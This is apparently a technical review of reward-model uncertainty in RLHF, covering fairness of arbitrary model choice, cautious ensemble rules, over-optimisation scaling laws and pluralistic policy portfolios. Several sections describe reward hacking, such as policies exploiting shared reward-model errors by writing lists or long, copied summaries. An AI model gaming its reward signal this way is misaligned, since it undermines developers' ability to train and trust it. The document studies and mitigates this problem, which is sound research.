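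Uncertainty strengthens the case, because a model's score only estimates a person's claim. In a widely used set of census data, 95% of people have the same recorded features as others in both the high-income and low-income classes, so no model could separate them reliably. Multiplicity strengthens the case further. Jain and colleagues say it seems unfair to set a person's chances by one naively chosen model when equally accurate models rate that person very differently. They also want to prevent people from being excluded by many decision-makers, and report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools.

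Choosing at random among equally good models spreads only the errors on which the models disagree. If every model rates some qualified people as poor risks, perhaps because the data omit whatever makes them qualified, those people have no chance whichever model is drawn. A lottery among people, weighted by the strength of their claims, would give them a small chance.

Broome's argument also depends on scarcity. It explains why the second patient should have had a chance at the only kidney, but if a hospital could treat both patients, drawing lots would be perverse.

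### How lay people judge multiplicity

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed the people such systems make decisions about. They recruited US adults online and ran a preregistered analysis of 358 responses. Participants first learned about two AI models that each classify four out of five pictures of cats and dogs correctly but make different mistakes. Each participant then considered one of eight uses of AI, including detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits, putting employees on probation and upgrading airline passengers. They rated whether the system would make good and fair decisions and whether using it was appropriate, then rated it again after learning that a second, equally good model often disagreed with the first.

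The overall rating did not change significantly (p = 0.70), whatever the stakes, but it combined two small changes in opposite directions. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the decisions fell by 0.12 points and ratings of whether the system was appropriate to use rose by 0.13. Meyer and colleagues found this split in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it runs against the concerns of academics, who usually worry more about whether an arbitrary procedure is legitimate than about whether its results are good.

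The participants had much firmer views on what to do when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected ways of settling such cases. If they had had no preferences, they would have chosen each method about half the times it was offered.

| When the two models disagree | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model and use its output | about 60% |
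| Give the person the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| Keep the original model's decision | about 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| Decide at random | 27.9% |

Support for a human expert was about 10 percentage points higher for high-stakes tasks. The options offered don't fully explain the support for a human, because 244 of the 358 participants mentioned one when asked in their own words how to settle a disagreement, before they saw any options. Only ten suggested chance, five of them for airline upgrades.

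Participants disliked keeping the original model, which is what developers normally do, but they disliked random selection more. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two options hardly differ for someone who uses the system once and can't see inside it. Participants may have expected a fixed model to be more accountable, or imagined using it repeatedly. School admissions have long used lotteries, so it is also possible that people accept chance when it is the whole procedure but resent it when a machine was supposed to find the answer.

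The survey's wording may have favoured the human expert. Participants read that the organisation had checked the AI by measuring how often it agreed with doctors, managers or other experts, which makes expert judgment the standard of correctness. They read nothing about how often experts disagree with each other. A survey that described doctors as equally inconsistent might find less enthusiasm for the human expert.

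Participants' second choice resembles the proposal in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) to reduce the variation between training runs and use the remaining disagreement to judge when a system should make no prediction. Meyer and colleagues caution that combining models to remove disagreement often adds little accuracy in social decisions, and that it hides the fact that equally good models disagreed, which makes a decision harder to challenge.

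The unchanged fairness ratings don't refute the philosophers. Meyer and colleagues offer three explanations that they cannot tell apart: the experts exaggerate the risk, lay people don't grasp it, or the survey failed to capture what people think. No participant learned that a decision about them personally depended on which model the organisation had picked, and Meyer and colleagues expect that this would lower the ratings. A survey can't settle whether a choice is fair, but a developer can use one to learn which explanations the public is likely to accept.

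### From loan decisions to conversation

These arguments apply directly when an employer or bank uses a language model to screen applicants. Ordinary conversation is another matter.

Replies from two policies can differ in hundreds of ways, most of them harmless, whereas a loan application ends in either approval or refusal, and the applicant clearly wants approval. Counting the replies that differ would therefore find multiplicity almost everywhere and tell a developer very little. Someone first has to name a property worth comparing. A meta-rule has the same limit, since it can list only properties that somebody has thought of.

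A bank also eventually learns whether the people it lent to repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. Conversations seldom provide even that much evidence. An unpaid loan can reveal a bad lending decision, but no later record could show which of OpenAI's models replied wrongly to the user who wanted a weapon for self-defence. The complaint that a rule misjudged a qualified person is therefore much weaker for conversations, but the complaint that nobody can justify the reply is just as strong.

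Broome's argument for lotteries also mostly doesn't apply here. Giving one user a good answer doesn't leave fewer for others, so users have no competing claims for a lottery to settle. Spreading mistakes over different people is still a possible reason to randomise, but it doesn't change the average size of the mistakes.

Creel and Hellman's concern about scale carries over best. In hiring, the danger is that one person meets the same rejection everywhere, while in conversation it is that everyone meets the same leaning. Suppose a thousand human advisers each lean to one side of a political question by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their leanings mostly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. If one policy replaces them all, with a leaning drawn from the same distribution, the standard deviation is 1 point and the leaning reaches everybody.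 Sampling doesn't prevent this, because a policy optimised for r′ gives every user the same 66% chance of C, even though their replies differ. Users can switch to another company's model, but that helps less if both companies built on the same base model.

The first stage of Creel and Hellman's argument, which tolerates arbitrary decisions, is more convincing for a single reply than for a loan, because little usually depends on one answer and the user can object or ask again. As an exception, a decider who has announced how it will decide may owe it to people to decide that way. OpenAI's Model Spec is such an announcement, so users have a specific complaint when a model departs from it, but not when several different replies all comply.

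No participant in the survey judged a chatbot, and the survey's most popular answer fits conversation badly because many questions have no expert whose verdict most users would accept. Meyer and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who saw conflicting outputs from generative AI trusted it less. A developer that reports how its candidate models differed may therefore lose some trust, even though Meyer and colleagues recommend this kind of openness for classifiers.

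## Choosing cautiously: worst-case and uncertainty-penalised rewards

A developer who can't justify picking one reward model over another can instead try to train a policy that does acceptably under every plausible one. This approach is called conservatism or pessimism. The developer lowers the estimated reward of a response when that estimate is uncertain, then optimises the policy against the lowered estimates. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones.

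### Formulas for caution

Suppose a developer has an ensemble, meaning several reward models r₁, …, rₙ trained for the same task. The most cautious rule gives each response y the lowest of their scores:

score(y) = min(r₁(y), …, rₙ(y)).

A milder rule takes the mean of the scores and subtracts a multiple k of their standard deviation (SD):

score(y) = mean(y) − k × SD(y).

An uncertainty-penalised reward is a kind of lower confidence bound, with the general form estimate(y) − λ × u(y), where u(y) is any measure of uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses such a bound to pick one response out of several. According to the paper, this should work as long as u is small for responses the policy typically produces and large for unusual ones.

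Other rules leave the scores alone and charge the policy for departing from the reference policy. The KL penalty in RLHF charges β × log(policy(y) / reference(y)) for each response. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this charge by the variance σ²(y) of the response's score, so the policy maximises the average of

reward(y) − β × σ²(y) × log(policy(y) / reference(y)).

The policy then pays little to favour a response whose reward is well known, and a lot to favour one whose reward is uncertain.

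### Why the minimum needs a common zero point

In the example with three responses, r gives A, B and C the scores (1, 0, −1) and r′ gives them (1, 0, 3). The lower score for each response is (1, 0, −1), so A is the best response by the worst-case criterion. Choosing A loses nothing if r is the true reward, but if r′ is, the developer forgoes 2 units of reward every time the policy produces A instead of C.

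Subtracting 4 from every score in r′ gives (−3, −4, −1). This changes neither how well r′ fits the comparisons nor the policy optimised for it. But the minimum of the two models now equals these shifted scores, so the best response is C. The optimised policy produces C 66% of the time, just as it would if the developer had ignored r, even though r ranks C last.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(preferred) + r(rejected))². In the example, A then scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5 in both models, whatever constants the models started with. C scores −1.5 in one model and 2.5 in the other, so taking the minimum across models again favours A.

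The choice of zero point can change the policy when a developer combines several reward models cautiously, although it makes no difference with a single model. If the developer sets C's score to 0 in both models, r becomes (2, 1, 0), r′ becomes (−2, −3, 0), and the minimum is (−2, −3, 0), which favours C. With this zero point, C is the only response whose score is certain, because both models give it 0. The penalty used by Eisenstein and colleagues avoids this problem because it sets the zero point using responses that people compared.

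### One formula behind several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who may change how much weight each reward model gets, but who pays a cost for moving away from the original weights. The worst the adversary can do to a response's score is

score(y) = −β × log(average of exp(−rᵢ(y) / β)).

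If β is very large, the adversary can hardly change the weights, so the score stays close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty for simplicity, although the two could differ.

The optimised policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score / β). Under the formula, this factor is the harmonic mean of the factors the individual models would give. For C, those factors are 0.14 under r and 403 under r′, and their harmonic mean is 0.27. The harmonic mean of n positive numbers is never more than n times the smallest, so a single model that gives a response a low score can keep its probability low, however high the other scores are.

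Here is how each rule scores C when β is 0.5 and both models use the same zero point. A scores 1 and B scores 0 under every rule.

| Rule | Score of C | Share of C in the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 3.5% |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0 | 0.5% |
| Formula of Hahami and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.13% |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.07% |
| Mean minus variance / (2β) | −3 | 0.001% |

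The formula reduces to the last rule if the uncertainty about a reward follows a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues recommend this rule as a default for small ensembles, but here it gives C a lower score than either model does. They warn that this can happen when β is small. Estimates of variance from small ensembles are also inaccurate. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the variance.

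The reference policy produces C 2% of the time, so every rule except the mean makes C rarer than it was before training, even though there is no evidence that C is bad.

### A guarantee for comparisons, and what it requires

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how well a cautious algorithm can do when people give feedback as comparisons. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, as when a developer freezes a language model and trains only one layer on top of it. Their algorithm fits the weights to n comparisons, then considers every set of weights that is still plausible given the data. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these sets gives it, measured relative to a fixed reference point v, and returns the policy with the highest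 score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy falls short of the best one by at most about

constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × U.

U depends on how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy's responses and v. It is small if people often compared responses that differ in the same way, and it grows without limit if no comparison gives information about that difference. The coverage condition is that U stays bounded.

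In the three-response example, let each response be a separate feature, with v set to B. If A is the best response, the comparisons cover the difference between A and B, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If C is the best, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find it. But the same bound holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the algorithm is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as always choosing A. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v, for much the same reason that the minimum needs a zero point among the judged responses.

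Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are, while the cautious policy's loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons are added. The highest score can mislead when people compared a response only once and happened to prefer it, because fitting that one comparison pushes the response's score as high as the model allows.

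The constant in the bound grows roughly exponentially with the size of the possible rewards. If rewards can range from -6 to 6, achieving the same guarantee as for rewards near zero takes about ten thousand times as many comparisons.

A more basic limit is that the guarantee depends on having the right features. Suppose the only feature is length, and B, A and C have lengths of 0, 1 and 3 units. People prefer A to B by 1, so the fitted model gives length a weight of 1 per unit and C a score of 3, which matches r′. With 1,000 comparisons, a 95% interval for the weight runs from 0.86 to 1.14. Even at the lower end, C scores 2.6 and A only 0.86, so the cautious policy chooses C. If people dislike very long responses, r is the true reward and the policy has chosen the worst option. Eisenstein and colleagues make the general objection that methods of this kind account for the limited number of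 comparisons but not for what the model learned in pretraining.

### Trusting reliable scores more

Banerjee and colleagues instead assume that the estimated reward of each response equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error. They also assume that the errors average zero and are independent across responses, and that the developer knows their variances. The ordinary method changes the reference policy in proportion to the estimated rewards. The variance-aware method first divides each estimate by the variance of its error. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the reference policy.

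In their illustration, the starting policy chooses each of three options equally often, and the worst option has by far the noisiest estimate. They simulated 1,000 sets of estimates. The ordinary method had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. (The second figure presumably comes from a fitted curve, since 1,000 simulations can't produce one and a half failures.)

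In the theorem, the cautious policy's whole advantage comes from the direction in which it moves, not from moving less. Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so going half as far in the same direction halves a gain or a loss but can't turn one into the other, and the length of the step cancels out of the proof. Moving less does shrink losses, however, and so reduces the variation in results. Banerjee and colleagues restrict the variance-aware policy to a region inside the ordinary policy's region, so their simulations of that variation mix the effects of direction and step length. The ordinary policies' results had 16 times the variance of the variance-aware policies' results when the error variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only 1.5 times when they ranged from 3 to 10.

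The proof also omits the requirement that a policy's probabilities sum to 1. As a result, its formula for the chance of failure changes when a constant is added to all the true rewards, which should make no difference. A similar argument shows that the inequality still holds with the requirement restored, provided no probability reaches zero.

The assumption of unbiased errors is harder to fix. If every reward model built on one base model gives C a similar high score when the truth is −1, the variance is small and the rule barely penalises C. Taking the minimum doesn't help much, since even the lowest score is high. The errors also need to be independent across responses. If a reward model overrates every response that contains a list, its errors on those responses add up instead of cancelling.

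Banerjee and colleagues used their ten reward models to train 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware copies of GPT-2. A larger reward model rated 29% of the ordinary copies and 5% of the variance-aware copies below the original GPT-2. They set the penalties so that both groups ended up about equally far from the original, which rules out the explanation that the variance-aware copies did better because they changed less. But all the copies learned from the average of the same ten reward models, so they differed through chance in reinforcement learning. The theorem instead concerns the risk of drawing an unlucky set of reward errors.

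Their tests with Qwen and Mistral models do draw new errors, but the test design builds in the assumption. A language model gives a range for each response's score, the training reward is drawn at random from that range, and the true reward is defined as the midpoint. Caution reduced the share of policies below the reference in all six combinations of models, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the weakest. Average rewards were statistically the same with and without caution in every experiment.

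### Over-optimisation and distance from the reference

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one fixed reward model, the gold model, stand in for people. The gold model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers trained other reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

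gain = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It is back to zero when d is e times as large, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

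A KL penalty can stop a policy before it goes too far along the curve. But Gao and colleagues found that, at the same distance from the starting policy, policies trained with the penalty had no measurably better gold score than policies trained without it. The example suggests that this is because KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the comparisons support the move. The policy optimised for r with β = 0.5 and the policy optimised for r′ with β = 1 both have a KL divergence of 0.34 from the reference. If r is true, the first earns 0.88 and the second earns 0.42, which is less than the reference policy's 0.47.

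Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a policy should go for a given amount of feedback. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a chance p of being a possible answer to a given prompt. With a limit K on the KL divergence and M comparisons, no method can raise the average reward by more than

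σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second term follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. A policy can gain only by choosing among those 2pM, because the expected reward of any other response is the average. The highest of that many normal draws grows very slowly as pM increases, so raising pM from 1,000 to a million lifts the limit by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

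*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training, which uses DPO to keep a reasoning model closer to its reference model, can make the model exploit the reward model more during later online training.

### Ensembles in practice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami and colleagues' summary, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, report that Coste and colleagues found no gain from more than three models. To save memory, Ahmed and colleagues replaced three separate models with three output layers on one shared network and took the lowest score. Policies trained with either version reached similar gold scores and avoided much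 of the decline that a single reward model produced.

These results depend on artificial labels. Ahmed and colleagues used a gold model that was a larger member of the same family as the reward models, so any error they shared would have counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion.

The researchers grouped reward models into ensembles of five, whose members came either from different pretraining runs or from the same one. They used each ensemble to choose the best of many summaries, then had a larger reward model compare that choice with a summary from the unoptimised policy. The results below are for ensembles of the largest reward models that averaged their members' scores.

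| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Using different pretraining runs cut the share of losses by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. The cautious rules added little. Taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives, while taking the mean was usually the best or close to it. Rules that penalise disagreement came out slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on the summary task. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from having models that make different mistakes.

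In reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward kept rising. This was most common with single reward models, still common with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and rare with ensembles whose members came from different runs. The larger model's scores may have been too high, since it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Judging the responses with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, revealed more over-optimisation.

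### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five reward models didn't remove their shared errors. On the assistant task, about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, but the policy trained against the mean wrote lists about half the time. On the summary task, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled both the length of its summaries and the amount of text copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, every policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

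This is probably because the models disagree mainly about close calls. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same direction. A slight preference for longer summaries among human raters becomes a strong preference for very long ones in every model, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a language model according to how confidently evaluators answered "yes" to questions about its solutions. Averaging the scores of four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, led to the same late collapse in training as letting the model evaluate itself. The evaluators were general language models rather than reward models trained on human comparisons, and using the minimum score instead of the mean might have delayed the collapse.

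Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that figure above two. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the ensemble can overrate the response it selects from several candidates. With σ = 1 and 16 candidates, the bound is 2.35 for one judge, 1.82 for five judges with that correlation, and 1.05 for five independent judges.

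They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If ten reward models all score C at 3, C may be worth 3, or it may be worth −1 with every model wrong by 4. The minimum, the standard deviation and the variance-weighted penalty depend only on these scores, so none of them can distinguish the two cases.

By contrast, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces the damage from their errors. This helps with errors due to chance, but averaging more runs only brings the result closer to the mean over all possible runs, which equals the true reward only if the runs' errors average to zero.

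Evidence from outside an ensemble can expose an error that all its judges share, but one outside judge is not enough. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that judge's ratings looks exactly like a shared error. Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem, and they are most convincing when they differ in kind, such as a program that checks answers and an outside judge.

Uncertainty can also be estimated from a single reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to do this, including ensembles of output layers and a Bayesian method that calculates a range for the final layer's weights. None was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. The comparison used a benchmark of fixed response pairs, not policy training,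 so it doesn't show whether the estimates stay reliable once a policy is trained to produce high-scoring responses.

### When caution preserves the reference policy's faults

Caution is most likely to help when people have compared responses close to the best ones and the remaining errors differ from model to model. Its effect then depends on the reference policy. In the example so far, the reference policy rarely produced C, the response that nobody judged. Suppose instead that it produces A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

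A developer could be cautious about C's score and use the minimum. Or the developer could be cautious about changing the policy where rewards are uncertain, and in the extreme case forbid any change to how often it produces C. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward if r is true | Average reward if r′ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.40 | 2.00 |
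| Minimum score | 84% | 11% | 5% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| No change to C | 35% | 5% | 60% | −0.25 | 2.15 |

Leaving C alone improves on the reference policy by 0.15 whichever reward is true, so it is the safe choice for a developer who mainly worries about making things worse. But if r is true, the policy still gives its worst response most of the time. Optimising the minimum nearly eliminates C, which is a large improvement if r is true but lowers the reward by about 1 unit if C was the best response.

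The two versions of the rule proposed by Banerjee and colleagues differ in this respect. Their theorem uses a squared penalty, which penalises any increase or decrease in the probability of an uncertain response. The logarithmic penalty they used in training becomes negative when a response is less likely than under the reference policy, so it rewards the policy for making uncertain responses less likely.

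Caution can't correct a bias that the reward models share with the reference policy. If the reward models in an ensemble were all built on Llama and agreed in giving higher scores to "Freedom", neither rule would have any disagreement to penalise, and training would strengthen the policy's preference for it. If the models do disagree, caution determines which mistake the developer risks, but only a person's judgment of C can show which reward is true.

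## Using disagreement between models: averaging, several policies and targeted feedback

A cautious developer treats disagreement between reward models about a response as a reason to avoid it. The disagreement also shows what the feedback left undecided. A developer can average the models, deploy several policies, ask people about the responses on which the models differ, or train models so that separate runs agree in the first place. Before choosing, the developer needs to know whether the disagreement is between the models or between the people who gave the feedback.

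### Disagreement between people and between models

In the example with three responses, the two kinds of disagreement fall on different comparisons.

| Comparison | Prediction of r | Prediction of r′ | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| C over A | 12% | 88% | Nobody compared them |
| C over B | 27% | 95% | Nobody compared them |

People are divided over A and B, and both reward models predict the split correctly. The models disagree only about C. Collecting more comparisons of A with B would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't reduce it.

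In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. People favoured different responses on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Few of these disagreements came from mistakes. In a sample that the researchers read, the most common cause was response length, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, judges disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better.

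Reward models trained in the usual way barely distinguished pairs of responses on which people disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. One model, trained to predict helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 from a single combined rating per response, scored its preferred response 1.57 points higher when nobody rejected the majority's choice and 1.34 points higher when people strongly preferred opposite responses. A language model acting as judge did no better. In one dataset, it picked a winner in 74% of the contested pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. A policy trained on such scores learns to satisfy one side much as it would if everyone agreed.

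Zhang and colleagues then trained models that predict a distribution of ratings instead of a single score. Given one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair, the best of these models identified the contested one 65% of the time, compared with about 49% for ordinary reward models, which is a real improvement but still weak detection. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks and finds that multiple peaks appear more often for responses that people disagreed about more.

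Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, sampled ten judgments of each training pair from one language model and trained the reward model to give the two responses closer scores when the judgments were evenly split. For 106 test pairs with no single correct answer, three people estimated what the public would prefer. The correlation between their estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Because the ten judgments all come from one model, their spread may not match the spread of opinion among people.

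Some splits may not reflect opinions at all, because people sometimes answer a comparison without having any underlying preference, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). If a developer reduces the votes to a majority before training, as is common, no reward model can learn the minority's reading of the request. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this point about pooling valid disagreement in general.

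Fang and colleagues list ensembles among the ways to represent a distribution of rewards. An ensemble represents differences between people only if its members learned different people's views. Ten copies of a reward model trained on the same pooled votes with different random seeds differ by chance, so their spread does not measure how divided the public is.

### Averaging the reward models

The average of r and r′ gives (A, B, C) the scores (1, 0, 1). A and C tie, although A scores 1 under both models and C scores −1 under one and 3 under the other. Someone who saw only the average could not tell that the models disagree about C.

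The tie also depends on weighting the models equally. With 60% of the weight on r, C scores 0.6 and A is best, but with 60% on r′, C scores 1.4 and is best. In an ordinary ensemble, the weights depend on how many models of each kind the developer happened to train.

A developer who thinks the reward models are equally likely to be right, and wants the best result on average, should still optimise their mean score. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each response's probability times its score, so its average result across the models equals its result under the average model. Averaging also avoids the problem that arbitrary constants cause for the minimum, since adding a constant to one model's scores shifts the mean score of every response by the same amount.

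Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, apply this argument to all the reward functions that fit an expert's demonstrations, instead of the few that a developer has trained. This set is infinite and its rewards can be arbitrarily large, so it has no average unless the rewards are restricted. Earlier work treated all reward values between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral choice can make some behaviours more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen. They instead limit how much reward an optimal policy can collect and how much reward a wrong action can lose. With these limits, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equally large set of reward functions.

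The average, which they call the centroid, then gives a reward of 1 to the action a perfect expert took in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. In states the expert never visited, their algorithm gives all actions the same reward. For one standard model of a noisily rational expert, the centroid's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

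Such a reward mostly favours repeating the expert's actions. In one set of simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers reversed the controls in the new environment, so that "right" moved the agent left. Policies optimised for the centroid behaved much like policies built to copy the expert's actions as closely as the new environment allowed. An expert who had pressed "right" to reach something on the right would now need to press "left", but the centroid still rewards pressing "right". The simulations compare behaviour and don't measure how well the average serves an expert's actual goal.

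In the three-response example, the average again depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the comparisons. C comes out level with B if we average over every score for C within 5 points of B's, but level with A if we use every score within 5 points of A's, and both ranges look neutral.

Rewards can also be averaged across people. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises the average reward across types of user. This rule, which the survey calls utilitarian, depends on a record of who made which choice, and that record is often missing.

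Averaging leaves the developer with a single policy and cancels much of the random error from training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it usually worked as well as anything else they tried. But where the feedback gives no information, as with C, the average hides the disagreement between models that fit the feedback equally well. A developer who averages should at least keep the individual scores.

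### Deploying several policies

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, want an ensemble that reproduces the divisions among people. Each reward model in it has a weight, and votes for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models voting for one response equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average of

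(weight of the models preferring the first response − share of people preferring it)².

By this measure, r and r′ make a poor ensemble. Both rank A above B, so the ensemble implies that everyone prefers A, but 27% of people prefer B. The error on that pair is 0.27², or about 0.07. A calibrated ensemble would need a model that ranks B first, and that model would fit the pooled comparisons worse than r does. The members of a calibrated ensemble can each fit a different part of the data, while every model in a Rashomon set has to fit all of it well.

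Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with every vote share known. But small ensembles come close. If a developer could draw k people at random and use each one's own reward function, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would reduce it to at most 0.01. The number of models needed for a given error doesn't grow with the population. They also prove that dropping members with extreme views reduces calibration only slightly.

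Developers see vote shares instead of people's reward functions, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns the vote shares, each later model learns the remaining error, and the procedure readjusts the weights after each addition. They tested this on four datasets, three with human judges and one with scores from models. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model that always votes for one side. This comparison favors the ensembles, since a single Bradley-Terry model can express a 73% split through the size of its score gap, though it can't give the other 27% their own policy.

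Many different ensembles can also be calibrated to the same feedback, so using an ensemble to represent disagreement among people brings back the original problem. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. An ensemble that gives half its weight to the ranking A, B, C and half to C, B, A fits perfectly. So does one split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. No ranking in the first ensemble puts B on top, and none in the second puts A on top, so the two would lead to different policies. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't distinguish between such ensembles, and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of responses.

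To check that the models within an ensemble differed, the researchers had every model rank 100 responses for each of 50 new prompts. On one dataset, the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Low correlations could come from distinct viewpoints. They could also come from noise, because each later model learns from the errors left by earlier ones and that dataset had only four votes per pair. The study used the highest-ranked responses as a stand-in for fine-tuned policies.

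A company that trained a policy for each reward model could show users several answers, match a policy to each user's stated preferences, or choose a policy at random for each request. With β = 0.5, the policy optimised for r produces C 0.07% of the time and the one optimised for r′ produces it 66% of the time, so choosing between them with equal probability would give users C about 33% of the time. This would reflect the developer's uncertainty without reducing it. The case for choosing at random is also weaker for conversation than for scarce goods. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

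Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, start from several known reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and ask how many policies would serve everyone who weights them differently. Their portfolio must contain, for every possible weighting, a policy that earns at least

(1 − ε) × (the best achievable result) − δ,

where the developer chooses the tolerances ε and δ. The algorithm lays out a grid of weightings and trains a policy only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. It then discards any policy that the others make unnecessary. In one experiment with four reward functions, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but the algorithm trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. The largest portfolios across all four tasks had between three and six.

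Evenly spacing the weights on two rewards is a poor way to get varied policies. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a policy with equal weights on two rewards answered almost the same way as the policy trained on one of them alone. A policy weighted roughly 70 to 30 gave a distinct answer. Counting policies can therefore overstate how many distinct options a user has.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers different ways of weighting given rewards, not rival rewards that fit the same feedback. The idea carries over to the example if the developer treats r and r′ as the two rewards. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, two policies are enough, one that always produces A and one that always produces C, because for every weighting at least one of them is best. The portfolio doesn't show which policy is right, but a user who tries both and keeps the one that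 produces C has made the comparison that was missing from the feedback.

### Asking people where the models disagree

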